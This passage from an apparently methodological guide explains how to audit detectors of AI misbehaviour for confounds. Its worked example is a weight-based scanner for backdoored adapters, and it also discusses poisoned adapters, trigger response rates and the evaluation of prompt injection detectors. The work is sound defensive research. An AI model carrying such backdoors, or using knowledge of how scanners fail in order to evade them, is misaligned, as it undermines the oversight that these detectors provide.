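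The distinction between a feature being detectable and a model using it is sound, but this experiment supports it only weakly. After only 60 training steps, the models got 28% and 30% of the original questions right, and 21% and 23% of the reworded ones. Guessing gives 25%, so they had almost no skill to lose. The transplant also seems to have carried the wrong feature, because right answers stood out by being human text, whereas the restored wrong answers came from a language model. Using a human-written passage from another document as the wrong answer would have been a better test.

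### Dose and response

A builder who can vary the strength of the behaviour can check whether the scores change with it. With everything else in the pipeline fixed, a stronger behaviour should generally raise the score. The builder can then vary the artefact while keeping the behaviour fixed, which should leave the score unchanged.

Mozaffari and Nadi used noise to find out what separated the first half of a video viewing from the second. They shifted each gaze point by a random amount and retrained the classifier. For a classifier based on how often the gaze returned to the same place, typical shifts of 4 degrees of visual angle lowered the AUC from 0.823 to 0.641. Across their classifiers, 2-degree shifts lowered the AUC about half as much as 4-degree shifts, and 1-degree shifts lowered it by at most 0.033. The classifiers therefore depended on the coarse layout of the gaze. Adding noise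 can't show which aspect of the layout mattered, because it changes several at once.

A rising curve is good evidence only if nothing else, such as the number of training steps, rises with the dose. The builder should also measure the behaviour instead of the ingredient meant to produce it, because some of Lelle's poisoned adapters had no working backdoor.

### Attribution methods

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a detector's output, often as a heat map. They can be quick to run, but they come last here because their results need to be confirmed by one of the other checks. Feng and colleagues point out that many attribution methods replace a complex model with a simpler approximation, which can be inaccurate just where the model behaves strangely.

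Even an accurate measurement of how strongly a detector responds can be ambiguous. *DECAF* (You, 2026) gradually reveals two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background, and tracks the difference between the model's outputs. A difference along the way may point in the same direction as the final one, point in the opposite direction, or vanish by the end. In tests on 72 image classifiers, the paper compares cases where the responses were almost equally large but the classifiers behaved differently when the background changed. The size of the response identified the behaviour 35.0% of the time, about the same as guessing among three options, while DECAF's breakdown identified it 96.4% of the time. The first figure is low partly because the cases were matched on size, but it still shows that a strong response to the background doesn't establish that the background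 decided the final output.

DECAF was validated with a simple intervention that builders could use directly. Networks learned to recognise shapes in scenes where wall colour was correlated with the label, and were then tested on images that reversed this link. Networks that relied on the wall lost accuracy. Across 52 saved networks, the loss had a correlation of 0.936 with DECAF's estimate of how much more they relied on the wall than on the shape.

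Attribution is also limited for detectors that use weights or activations. It may locate the layer or direction that drives the score, but the same layer or direction can contain both artefacts and evidence of the behaviour.

### Auditing an AUC of 0.99

Suppose a paper reports an AUC of 0.99 for a scanner that detects backdoored adapters from their weights. The test set has 500 backdoored and 500 clean adapters, and the builders have confirmed that every backdoor works. In the training logs, 98% of the backdoored adapters trained for three epochs, while 98% of the clean ones trained for two. Suppose also that the scanner can detect the number of epochs from the weights and that the backdoor leaves its own, weaker trace, with both signals as strong as in the earlier worked example.

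The auditor starts with a blind baseline that uses only the logs. The number of epochs gives an AUC of 0.98, so it could account for nearly the whole score, but this result doesn't yet show that the scanner uses the epoch count.

For a placebo test, the auditor makes 100 clean adapters with the script that made the backdoored ones, but leaves out the poisoned examples. The script trains about 98 of them for three epochs, and the scanner flags about 98. The scanner is therefore responding to the pipeline, and it would flag too many ordinary three-epoch adapters to be useful.

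Comparing backdoored and clean adapters trained for the same number of epochs tests whether the scanner detects anything else. Among the three-epoch adapters, 490 are backdoored and 10 are clean, and the counts are reversed among the two-epoch ones. Of the 250,000 pairs of one backdoored and one clean adapter, $2\times490\times10=9{,}800$ have equal epochs. The AUC on those pairs is 0.76, with a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.87. The interval is wide because each of these pairs includes one of just 20 adapters with an epoch count unusual for their class.

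Shuffling labels within the two epoch groups gives a null distribution of AUCs centred on 0.98, with 95% of values between about 0.975 and 0.985. The observed 0.99 lies above that range, so the number of epochs can't explain the whole score. The remaining 0.01 could still come from a second artefact, such as different carrier data.

The auditor obtains backdoored and clean adapters from another laboratory, all trained for two epochs. The AUC is again 0.76, which suggests that the remaining signal isn't specific to the first laboratory. But at the paper's threshold, the scanner catches only about 0.03% of the new backdoors. If the AUC had dropped to 0.5, a second artefact would have been the more likely explanation, though the other laboratory's backdoors might also have left a different trace.

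A transplant then measures the effects of the extra epoch and the backdoor separately. Giving a clean adapter a third epoch raises its score by about 7.8, the difference between $-3.89$ and $+3.89$. Adding a backdoor without changing the number of epochs raises the score by 1 on average.

Finally, the auditor trains two-epoch adapters with backdoors that respond to their triggers 25%, 50% and 100% of the time, using the same number of training steps for each. If the average score rises with the response rate, the remaining 0.76 probably reflects the backdoor. A flat result would suggest that it reflects some part of the recipe that all the backdoored adapters share.

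The score to report is then 0.76, with its interval, for adapters trained for the same number of epochs. The builders also need to retrain the scanner on matched adapters, because its current threshold depends almost entirely on the epoch count.

### What a paper has to disclose

Few papers publish enough for such an audit. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluated prompt injection detectors and tried to check whether their training data contained material from the tests. This was possible for only two detectors. The developers of one had released its training data, and the developers of the other had released the script that assembled its training data from public datasets. For the rest, the study could only repeat what the developers stated, which was at most the names of their data sources.

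Summaries of a pipeline can also leave out what matters. According to Xin, GooseReason's description presents a single procedure for writing wrong answers, and only reading individual questions revealed that the programming ones worked differently. For a reader to run the checks above, a paper needs to provide:

- every step of the pipeline for each class, and for each subgroup if the steps differ;
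- a record for each sample with its label, source, date, length, file properties, random seed and matched partner, if any;
- every filter, and how many samples it removed from each class;
- the detector's raw score for each test sample, and the fold it belonged to;
- the evidence that each bad sample shows the behaviour;
- the number of independent sources or training runs behind the samples;
- every detector, layer and setting that the builders tried, and the data they used to choose among them;
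- the samples, or the code that makes them, with an option to run the bad pipeline without creating the behaviour.

Some dataset builders have good reasons to withhold bad samples, such as when the samples contain working attacks. If they release the record and score for each sample, readers can still run blind baselines on the recorded properties and compute AUCs within groups.
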